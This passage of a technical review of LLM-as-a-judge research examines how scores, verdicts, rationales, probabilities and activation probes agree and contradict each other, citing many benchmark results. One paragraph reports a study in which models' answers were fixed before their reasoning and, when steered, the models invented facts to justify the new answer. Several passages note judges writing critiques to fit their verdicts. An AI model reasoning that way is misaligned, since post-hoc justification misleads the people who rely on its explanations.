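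The findings on position bias do conflict. Wang and colleagues found that a chain of thought made severe position bias more common, whereas thinking made Qwen 3 4B's verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* supports the second result, since its judges generally became less consistent when the prompt told them to leave out their explanation. Researchers could separate the effect of the format from that of the reasoning by having Qwen 3 score both answers with thinking on and off.

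Newer and larger judges seem to gain little from writing a brief explanation before the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human preferences on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The judges assessed each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie. When they assessed all five in one run, writing a rationale before each verdict raised F1, averaged over wins, losses and ties, by 1.4 points on average. The three weakest judges gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points, so the other nine must have lost about half a point on average. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before replying, so they may have reasoned even when the prompt didn't ask for a rationale.

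### Comparing every pair before ranking

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank longer lists of six or seven answers. It ranked them less accurately when it first compared every pair, writing only the winner of each, without reasoning. This closely resembles scoring before choosing, because the judge writes intermediate judgments and then a final one that can depend on them. The table shows how often each output put a pair of answers in the right order.

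| Output | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 86.1 | 69.9 | 86.8 |
| Ranking after written comparisons | 82.2 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| The written comparisons themselves | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.8 |

Nectar is a collection of prompts with seven answers each. Its labels here come from GPT-4o's own verdicts on separate pairs, so the Nectar figures measure the judge's agreement with itself.

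GPT-4o's final ranking was a little more accurate than the comparisons that preceded it, so the model corrected some of its mistakes. The final ranking was still less accurate than GPT-4o's direct rankings, even though those showed more position bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparisons act like a chain of thought and lead the judge to commit too early.

Writing two scores should do less harm than comparing seven answers in pairs, because it gives the judge far fewer chances to make a hasty mistake or contradict itself. Seven answers require 21 comparisons, and the judge writes them all in one pass, with each pair in only one order.

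### Analyzing each answer separately

A judge in the scores-then-verdict format sees both answers while it scores them. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) suspected that seeing both encourages a judge to focus on superficial differences, such as a more fluent style. In their method, PRePair, the judge analyzes each answer in a separate run without seeing the other, then reads both analyses in a third run and chooses.

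They tested it on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction. They also tried having the judge write the same two analyses in one run, while seeing both answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Chain of thought | Two analyses, one run | Two analyses, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
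| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Analyzing each answer in turn barely helped when the judge could see both. GPT-4o mini gained less than a point that way, but ten points when it analyzed each answer in a separate run. If scores behave like these analyses, a judge that sees both answers while scoring them one at a time will get little of the benefit of independent assessment. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, gained almost nothing from either method, with an improvement of one pair out of 319.

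A correct analysis did not guarantee a correct verdict. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts that judges gave after a chain of thought, and found that 64 accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses. An explanation can identify a flaw and still argue for the wrong answer. Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators read rationales for verdicts that people disagreed with, without showing them the answers. The annotators could tell which answer the judge had chosen in 87 percent of cases, and only 2 percent of the rationales pointed to the answer that people preferred.

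On the more ordinary pairs of MT-Bench, PRePair brought no clear benefit. GPT-4o stayed at about 69 percent, and GPT-4o mini fell from 67.2 to 64.1 percent. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, when they retested the method with 11 open models on five datasets. Overall, PRePair averaged 74.0 percent, a direct verdict 72.3 and a chain of thought 71.2. PRePair led the direct verdict by 71.5 to 61.7 percent on LLMBar-Adversarial but averaged slightly lower across the other four datasets, at 74.6 percent against 75.0.

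A better prompt improved the verdicts nearly as much as the separate analyses did. Shi and colleagues wrote their own direct prompt, instructing the judge to check factual accuracy and instruction-following, and it averaged 73.7 percent in a single run. The largest improvement came from showing the judge a reference answer by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11, with instructions on how to use it. That raised the average to 79.1 percent. A stronger model's answer can contain information that the judge doesn't have, unlike the judge's own scores or analyses.

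### Scoring by criterion

A judge can score each answer on several criteria, instead of giving it one score, and then choose. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of computer programs that people had voted on. Its main judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, agreed with 60.4 percent of the votes when it chose directly. When it first generated criteria for the task and scored each program separately on them, agreement fell to between 47.5 and 49.6 percent. Adding a final judge that compared the two programs raised it only to 50.3 percent.

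Of these experiments, this one is closest to a prompted scores-then-verdict judge, and its verdicts were ten points worse than verdicts without scores. With 3,785 test pairs, chance can't explain that gap. If the final judge was given the programs as well as the scores, as it is in Li and colleagues' finished system, it could have ignored the scores and matched the direct verdicts. Apparently the criteria or the scores made its verdicts worse. But the judge scored each program without seeing the other, whereas a scores-then-verdict judge can see both while scoring.

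The judge did much better when it compared the programs on each criterion instead of scoring them separately. With a more elaborate way of generating criteria, its accuracy rose from 55.0 percent to 61.8 percent when it named a winner for each criterion and then an overall winner. That is only 1.4 points above the accuracy of the direct verdict, a little more than one standard error.

The finished system reached 66.3 percent, but much of that came from guidance about what people tend to value, which a language model had drawn from other votes. The same guidance raised the direct judge to 64.4 percent, so breaking the decision into criteria seems to add about two points, with or without the guidance.

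PRIMEAPE provides another test of whether earlier judgments help later ones. Judges assessed five criteria either in a single run, where later verdicts could draw on earlier ones, or in separate runs. Without rationales, separate runs lowered average F1 by only 0.2 points, so seeing the earlier verdicts made almost no difference. With rationales, separate runs were worse for every judge, by 3.0 points on average. The rationales from separate runs were about twice as long and agreed less often with the human preference.

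Criteria help most when they supply information the judge lacks. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen 3 4B a detailed rubric that defined a correct refusal and penalized needless ones. With thinking off, the rubric raised accuracy from 84.2 to 95.3 percent. Turning thinking on without the rubric raised it to 87.7 percent. The correct verdict on these pairs depends on a policy, and a judge cannot work out an unfamiliar policy by reasoning about the two responses.

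### Choosing when the scores tie

A verdict can add most to scores when the scores are tied, which happens often with prompted judges. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) reports that the tie rate depends on the output format and hardly at all on which of three judges is used, when the judge always writes its most likely token. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values and gave the same score to both answers in 67 percent of pairs.

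That study then asked the judge to compare the answers directly. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels favored one answer, the judge named a winner 97.9 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5 percent. It was right 66.3 percent of the time when the true difference was small and 94.1 percent when it was large, so some very unequal answers had received the same score.

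## When a judge's scores contradict its verdict

A judge that gives two answers the same score and then prefers one of them has contradicted itself, if only slightly. *TrustJudge* calls this score-comparison inconsistency. Let S_a and S_b be the scores of the two answers, and let C be 1 if the verdict favors A, −1 if it favors B and 0 if it is a tie. The judge is inconsistent when

(S_a > S_b and C ≤ 0) or (S_a < S_b and C ≥ 0) or (S_a = S_b and C ≠ 0)

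The formula covers three situations, shown here with scores out of 5.

| Contradiction | Score for A | Score for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower-scored answer wins | 3 | 4 | A is better |
| Equal scores, but one answer wins | 4 | 4 | A is better |
| Unequal scores, but a tie | 4 | 3 | Tie |

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs on which any of these three happens. It counts them equally, although only the first is a reversal. The other two can arise just because one format allows finer distinctions.

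### Contradictions between separate runs

*TrustJudge* reports conflict ratios on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The judges scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In other runs they compared the two answers in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

| Judge | Conflict ratio with whole-number scores | Conflict ratio with TrustJudge's scores |
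|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

TrustJudge tries to reduce these conflicts by asking the judge for a score out of 100, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converting the result back to the original scale. Two answers that would both have received a 4 might then get 3.8 and 4.2. The finer scale and the averaging each seem to help on their own. For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging on the five-point scale gave a conflict ratio of 17.1 percent, and the 100-point scale alone gave 17.9 percent.

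Part of this improvement may be mechanical. Suppose a judge gives equal scores on 16 of 100 pairs and its verdict names a winner on all 16. Adding a tiny random number to each score would break the ties and remove about half of the 16 contradictions without adding any information. TrustJudge's averages are better than random tiebreakers, since Wang and colleagues found that such averages usually favor the better answer when the written scores tie. But accuracy improved only modestly. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's scores were closer than the whole-number scores to human-checked reference scores in 45 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the judge.

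DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, had a conflict ratio of 58.8 percent, about twice that of Llama 3.1 8B. *TrustJudge* suggests that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge.

Other judges contradict themselves about as often. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *FairJudge* that the pointwise and pairwise judgments of eight judges agreed only 46.0 to 60.6 percent of the time. Size made little difference, with 52.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 54.2 percent for Qwen3 8B. They then trained a judge in three stages, the last of which rewarded it for reaching the same conclusion in both formats. The training raised consistency from 60.6 to 65.5 percent. The judge's agreement with the reference labels was 71.5 percent with the last stage and 68.9 percent without it, so training for consistency did not reduce accuracy.

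In all these experiments, the judge wrote its scores and its verdict in separate runs, so the verdict could not draw on the scores. The judge may also have applied different criteria once it saw both answers. Contradictions should be rarer when the judge can see the scores it has just written, so the conflict ratio of 23 percent probably overstates how often a scores-then-verdict judge would override its scores.

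### Small score gaps and forced choices

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined what happens when the scores are nearly equal. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order randomized, and scored every answer 50 times on its own. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini.

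The judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same pair. For one reasoning question the figure was 56 percent, which could exceed half because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into an unstable verdict.

That explanation fits the pairs on which the verdict kept changing. But the median rate of change was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, so on most pairs the judge gave the same verdict nearly every time despite the small gap in scores. Scores above 9 leave little room at the top of the scale, so the verdicts may have reflected real differences that the scores compressed. They may also have reflected a stable bias, such as a preference for one model's style. Distinguishing these possibilities would require labels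 showing which answer was better.

A small gap between averages can also be meaningful. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of 0.1. A gap of 0.36 would then be well above what chance would produce.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* has reference labels. The study's judge, GPT-5, gave coarse scores that often tied, and it also directly compared the answers in 7,000 pairs.

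| Method | Ties | Accuracy, with half credit for ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the judge's gain over random choice as a share of the maximum possible gain. If two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.5, random choice averages 0.70 and perfect choice gives 0.90. A recovery of 21.1 percent corresponds to an average of 0.74, and 61.2 percent to 0.82. Both figures in the table are inflated because 500 of the pairs compare an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

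By TrustJudge's formula, GPT-5 contradicted itself on more than half of the 7,000 pairs, because it almost always named a winner when its scores tied. Those verdicts were usually right when the labels favored one answer, so most of these contradictions came from differences that the judge could detect when it compared the answers but that were missing from its scores.

### Contradictions inside one output

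A judge overrides its own scores only when it writes a conflicting verdict in the same output as the scores. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge, built on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, whose training discourages this. The judge gives each answer a helpfulness score and ranks the two answers. A correct ranking earns 4 points, and a ranking that disagrees with the scores loses 0.5 points. The judge can therefore still earn 3.5 points for a correct ranking that contradicts its scores, but it earns nothing for a wrong ranking that matches them.

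The reward falls when the scores contradict the verdict and as they move away from reference values. Without the second penalty, the judge could pick a winner first and then write uninformative scores to match, such as 9 and 8, without losing any reward.

A judge's explanation can also contradict its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges decided whether single answers met given criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B checked whether each judge's critique supported its verdict. The critique and verdict matched more often in seven of eight settings when the judge wrote the verdict before the critique. They also matched more often in seven of eight settings when the verdict was "true" or "false" instead of a score from 0 to 10.

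A critique written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so the higher consistency must come from judges writing critiques to fit their verdicts. Writing the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weaker judge, and an inaccurate pair of scores might do the same.

Even when a model writes its explanation first, its answer may already be determined. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the classifiers had identified, the model changed its answer, sometimes inventing facts to support the new one or giving reasons that did not imply it. The tasks did not involve judging, but if a judge's verdict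 is also determined this early, its scores and verdict could agree because both reflect the same early decision, even if the scores have no effect on the verdict.

Swapping the written scores would show whether the verdict depends on them. Judges don't always respond as they should when researchers edit other parts of the context. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did for only 16.8 percent of answers written by Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by LLaMA. Faulty reversals may account for some of the failures, because a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, although the researchers checked them by hand.

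Judges can also respond to a number without its value mattering much. In the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a random low "prior score" and the text around it noticeably changed the probabilities of GPT-4.1's own scores, but changing the prior score within the failing range made comparatively little difference. A judge that treated its own scores this way would react to a low score but hardly distinguish a 2 from a 3.

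*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that judges often reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, and that training on verdicts alone made their reasoning less like that of people. Judges trained to match human reasons as well as verdicts were about 5 points more accurate on average across RM-Bench and JudgeBench. J1's training in the scores-then-verdict format also rewarded only the verdict, so a correct verdict from J1 does not show that its scores were sound.

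### Why most contradictions should involve close answers

In the measurement model, separate scores and a direct verdict are two noisy readings of the same difference in quality. Let p_s be the probability that the scores favor the better answer and p_v the probability that the verdict does. If their errors are independent and there are no ties, the probability of a contradiction is

p_s(1 − p_v) + (1 − p_s)p_v

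Suppose each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the direct comparison estimates the difference with a noise standard deviation of only 0.63.

| True difference in quality | Scores right | Verdict right | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 79% | 42% |
| 1 | 76% | 94% | 27% |
| 2 | 92% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 3 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2% |

Frequent contradictions between similar answers are therefore what the model predicts. Frequent contradictions between very unequal answers would be evidence against it.

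*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested the same prediction on verdict flips, which gives indirect evidence about scores. It used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades, and these human judgments showed how far apart the texts in each pair were. Six LLM judges compared the texts in both orders. On the readability task, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict when the order changed on 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 percent of the most distant quarter. All six judges were more consistent on distant pairs in both tasks.

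Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistency is less likely on distant pairs and therefore more serious. The log-odds of the expected verdict equal the difference between the two texts' log-worths. If that difference is 0.1, the expected verdict is 1.1 times as likely as the opposite one, so a flip is unsurprising. If it is 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as likely, and a flip probably indicates a fault in the judge. Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few combinations.

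Gemma 3 4B is the exception that noise can't explain. On the readability task, it changed its verdict on 54 percent of the most distant pairs, and its inconsistent verdicts always favored the text shown first, which is position bias. Its overall ranking was still nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4 nano's, because Brocai and Becker showed every pair in both orders, which largely canceled the bias.

Tied scores mostly follow the same pattern and are more common when two answers are close in quality. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analyzed scores that GPT-4.1 nano had given to pairs of answers to the same prompt. The model gave tied scores to 12 of 14 pairs from nearly identical systems, but to only 2 of 20 pairs in which one system was deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 sometimes gave tied scores even when the reference labels were far apart. When scores and verdict conflict over answers of very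 different quality, a coarse scale or a bias is a more likely cause than ordinary noise.

### Preference cycles

A stable preference cycle would be a much deeper problem than a contradiction between close answers. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in a clear majority of runs with the order balanced. In the models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry, an answer wins most of the time only if its quality is higher. The three qualities would have to satisfy

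q_a > q_b > q_c > q_a

which is impossible, so no single quality scale could explain the verdicts. A judge might produce such a cycle by emphasizing accuracy when it compares A with B, courtesy when it compares B with C, and brevity when it compares C with A.

The cycle must persist over many runs because noise can also create one. If three answers are equally good and the judge tosses a coin for each verdict, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25 percent of the time.

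*TrustJudge* found violations of transitivity in 7.2 percent of sets of four answers with Llama 3.1 70B and 32.4 percent with Llama 3.2 3B. But these figures include cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. They also include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie, which may not be a mistake. If the answers' qualities are 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the judge can detect only differences of at least 0.5, it should tie the middle answer with each of the others and prefer the best to the worst.

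Brocai and Becker counted strict cycles separately and found them in 0.0 percent of triples for every judge on both tasks. Violations with two ties and one winner made up 3.6 to 29.3 percent of triples. The result supports placing readability and essay quality each on a single scale, but chatbot answers can be good in more varied ways. The lack of cycles also doesn't show that the scale measures quality, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

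TrustJudge reduces these violations by adding the probabilities of each verdict across the two orders. Suppose the judge's probabilities for A, B and a tie are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the other. The most likely verdicts disagree, which would normally count as a tie, but the totals are 1.05, 0.75 and 0.20, so A wins. For Llama 3.1 70B, this lowered violations from 7.2 to 1.9 percent of sets of four and raised the share of correct verdicts from 80.4 to 81.6 percent. That share rose more for Llama 3.2 3B, from 72.1 to 78.9 percent.

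### Trusting the verdict, trusting the scores, or abstaining

A developer who finds a contradiction can follow the verdict, follow the scores, or decline to choose. Suppose the verdict is right on 80 percent of pairs and the scores on 70 percent, again with independent errors and no ties. They agree on 62 of 100 pairs and are right on 56 of those. On the other 38, the verdict is right 24 times and the scores 14 times.

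| Policy for the 38 contradictions | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Trust the verdict | 80 |
| Trust the scores | 70 |
| Abstain, and toss a coin | 75 |
| Abstain, and ask someone who is right 95% of the time | 92 |

When a judge's scores contradict its verdict and there is no other source to consult, the best policy is to trust whichever of the two is more accurate. Abstaining on these pairs raises accuracy on the others to 90 percent, but it improves the final decisions only if a better source decides the pairs the judge skipped.

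The evidence for trusting the verdict is strongest when the scores tie, as in GPT-5's direct comparisons, and it doesn't show that a verdict should override a clear lead in the scores. Direct comparison can also use too much of a limited budget. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that when judges had to choose among four answers on a strict budget, comparing every pair worked worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

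A weak judge's scores may be better than its verdicts, as they were for the three small models that Wang and colleagues tested without written reasoning. Sood argues more generally for trusting which score is higher but not the size of the gap. Across pairs formed from 480 labeled answers, most of which matched answers to different prompts, the higher-scoring answer was the better one 73.6 percent of the time. For the 26 pairs that shared a prompt and did not tie, the figure was 84.6 percent. However, 18 of those 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The judge got all of these right but only four of the other eight, no better than guessing.

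A higher score can also be a poor guide to what people prefer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored answers separately for accuracy. When two scores differed, the higher-scored answer won 58 percent of 67,321 comparisons that people had voted on, with ties counting as half a win. When the scores fell into different broad bands, it won 64 percent. Voters may have cared about more than accuracy, so some disagreement is expected.

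Abstaining requires a way to identify the doubtful pairs. In the best-of-N experiments, a small gap between scores only weakly predicted when a more reliable label would help. Wide confidence intervals and disagreement between repeated runs worked better, but captured only 26 percent of the benefit of perfect selection.

The developer can instead repeat the comparison and take a majority vote. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95 percent probability, though the least stable questions needed 15. Like averaging scores, voting reduces noise but not bias.

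## Averaging scores and reading them from the model's probabilities and activations

A written score is one draw from the judge's score distribution, which a program can read from the model's probabilities. If scores are noisy observations of quality, both the average of many draws and the full distribution should rank two answers better than a single draw does.

With either method, a program compares two averages and picks the winner. In the scores-then-verdict format, the judge samples each score only once before giving its verdict.

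### Averaging repeated runs

Whitehouse and colleagues tested averaging with their 70B pointwise judge on PPE Correctness. The judge gave the better answer the higher score on 65.0 percent of pairs with one score per answer, and on 74.8 percent with the mean of 32 scores per answer.

Most of this gain comes from ties. The judge gave both answers the same score on 13.7 percent of pairs, and the figure of 65.0 percent counts all of those as errors. With half credit for ties, accuracy from single scores is already

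65.0 + 13.7 / 2 = 71.9 percent

A coin toss would therefore have gained about 7 of the 10 points, and averaging added about 3. The test had about 12,700 pairs, so a 3-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The gain from averaging is slightly larger if a few averages still tied.

The judge's published overall accuracy with averaging is 74.8, but its accuracies on the five parts of the test have a mean of 77.8. The result for coding problems is probably a misprint, since it is given as 81.9 and would have to be about 67 to match the overall figure. If the overall figure is wrong instead, averaging added about 6 points rather than 3.

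Repeating the verdict helped much less. A majority vote over 32 verdicts from the 70B pairwise judge raised accuracy from 72.9 to 73.7 percent. This judge had no ties to break, and a vote does not count how strongly each run favored its choice. Voting also lowers accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge is right in 60 percent of runs on one pair and 40 percent on another, a majority vote over 32 runs, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right about 87 percent of the time on the first pair and 13 percent on the second. Average accuracy across the two pairs stays at 50 percent.

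The averaged pointwise scores did about a point better than the pairwise vote but needed twice as many runs, because each answer requires its own 32 runs. Whitehouse and colleagues also averaged scores from judges that see both answers. With more runs, position-consistent accuracy rose and ties became rarer at both 8B and 70B.

How much there is to gain depends on how noisy the scores are. In Yagubyan's experiment with repeated scoring, 44.7 percent of the variance in pointwise scores came from differences between runs on the same question, and 55.3 percent from stable differences between questions. If the noise is independent, the stable share of the variance in an average of k scores is

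0.553 / (0.553 + 0.447 / k)

That is 83 percent for four scores and 98 percent for 32. The noise share was probably high in this experiment because the answers differed little in quality. Nearly all of them were good, with averages above 9 out of 10.

### Using the whole score distribution

Running a judge 32 times is expensive. If the judge writes its score immediately, a single run is enough to find the average that infinitely many draws would approach, because the model computes a probability for every possible score before it writes one. The probability-weighted mean is

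E[s] = Σ_k k · P(s = k)

Suppose a judge scores two answers separately, with these probabilities.

| Score | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 8.2 | 7.8 |

The most likely score is 8 for both answers, so a judge that always writes its most likely score produces a tie. If it samples each score instead, A comes out ahead 45 percent of the time, B 13 percent, and they tie 42 percent of the time. Comparing the mean scores always puts A ahead. Averaging 32 samples for each answer would put A ahead more than 99 percent of the time.

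When the judge reasons before scoring, the weighted mean covers only the scores that could follow one chain of thought, while averaging repeated runs also covers different chains of thought.

Wang and colleagues compared the weighted mean with the most likely score across four judges, several output formats and two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The gain was large when the judges scored answers separately and small when they scored both answers together. The table gives the judges' percentage accuracy on RewardBench when they used no chain of thought, with ties given half credit.

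| Judge | Separate, most likely score | Separate, mean | Together, most likely score | Together, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 68.9 | 71.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 70.8 |

Nearly all of the gain for separate scores comes from ties. On GPT-4o's ties (17 percent of pairs), the mean is 72 percent accurate, 22 points better than a coin toss. This accounts for 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. When the most likely scores did not tie, they were about as accurate as the means.

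The smaller gains in the last two columns are more relevant to a judge in the scores-then-verdict format, because it also sees both answers. It can separate close answers when it writes the second score, so fewer ties may remain for the mean to break. Wang and colleagues also averaged the scores over both orders of presentation, which breaks some ties by itself.

The method of comparing two distributions made little difference. One alternative to comparing means is to take the probability that a random draw for A beats a random draw for B and subtract the probability that it loses, which gives 0.45 − 0.13 = 0.32 in the example. This rule was right on 87.8 percent of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o and 78.9 percent with Llama, almost the same as the mean. Penalizing an answer for its chance of a low score raised accuracy by about half a point.

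A judge also assigns probabilities to its possible verdicts. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason about each RewardBench pair in both orders and call the first answer better, equal or worse. Combining the most likely verdict from each order gave 56.7 percent accuracy, because opposite verdicts canceled and earned half credit. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict, as *TrustJudge* does, gave 73.1 percent. When position bias changes a verdict, the judge is often less confident in one order than in the other, and that difference is missing from the written verdicts.

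### Ratings, yes/no probabilities and probes

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how unstable written scores are. Twelve judges rated the answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time. Each judge rated each answer ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50 percent of the time.

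The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave the answers GPT-4 rejected an average of 7 to 8, which left little room to rate its preferred answers higher. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher on 50.1 percent of pairs and tied on 42.5 percent. Moving to ten points cut ties to 27.1 percent but raised the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 7.4 to 11.7 percent. With half credit for ties, accuracy improved only from 71.4 to 74.8 percent.

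Girrbach and colleagues tried three replacements for the written rating. The first was the probability-weighted mean, and the second was the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good. The third was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at the point where the rating would appear. Unlike the other two methods, the probe requires labels, because its weights are trained on pairs with known preferences. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten sets of pairs, with ties in the written ratings broken at random.

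| Judge | Written rating, 1 to 10 | Weighted mean | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The weighted mean gained 4 to 6 points for three of the judges and failed for the other two. Prometheus did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number or only "yes" or "no", so the probabilities where the answer should have been were useless. Qwen3 14B lost 10 points, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. A developer should check the weighted mean on labeled pairs before relying on it.

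For both of these judges, a probe recovered information that the probabilities had missed. But a probe is partly a new judge. Phi-4's probe beat its weighted mean by 19 points on JudgeBench and trailed it by 13 on RewardBench, which would be odd if the two measured the same assessment and differed only in noise.

The weighted mean's advantage also nearly disappeared when the task was to match ratings of single answers, where ties matter less. Its average correlation with the reference ratings was 0.59 for Phi-4, 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene, compared with 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63 for written ratings. The weighted mean seems to help mainly by separating answers that receive the same written rating.

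### Is there an assessment behind the score?

If a score reports an assessment the model has already formed, the model's activations should contain that assessment just before the score appears. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, classifiers trained on activations were, on some tests, far better at predicting human preferences than the judges' own verdicts were. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a similar result for scores. Two judges with 27 billion parameters rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. For each criterion, Haldar and colleagues selected a few dozen features of the activations that tracked expert ratings, trained a probe on 1,280 of the summaries and tested it on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

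| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, though the two gains on relevance are small enough to be due to chance. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the probe learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. Haldar and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the judge's own score output, using the same labels. This second probe did better than the raw scores but worse than the probe on the activations.

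The fluency result could mean that the judges' internal assessments were better than the scores they reported, but it could also arise because the judges and the experts applied different standards. The prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and every summary in the set is in lower case. A judge that marked summaries down for this would still be reporting its assessment faithfully. The probe could then succeed by finding other information in the activations that the judge had not used for its score. Haldar and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the judge uses these features at all.

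To find out what a judge uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the score moves. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The models rated sentences, reviews and chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each test used two prompts that differed only in the text under judgment, one deserving a high rating and one a low rating. For every connection between two parts of the network, Feldhus and colleagues estimated how much it contributed to the difference in the weighted mean rating:

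importance = (S_1 − S_2) · ∇R

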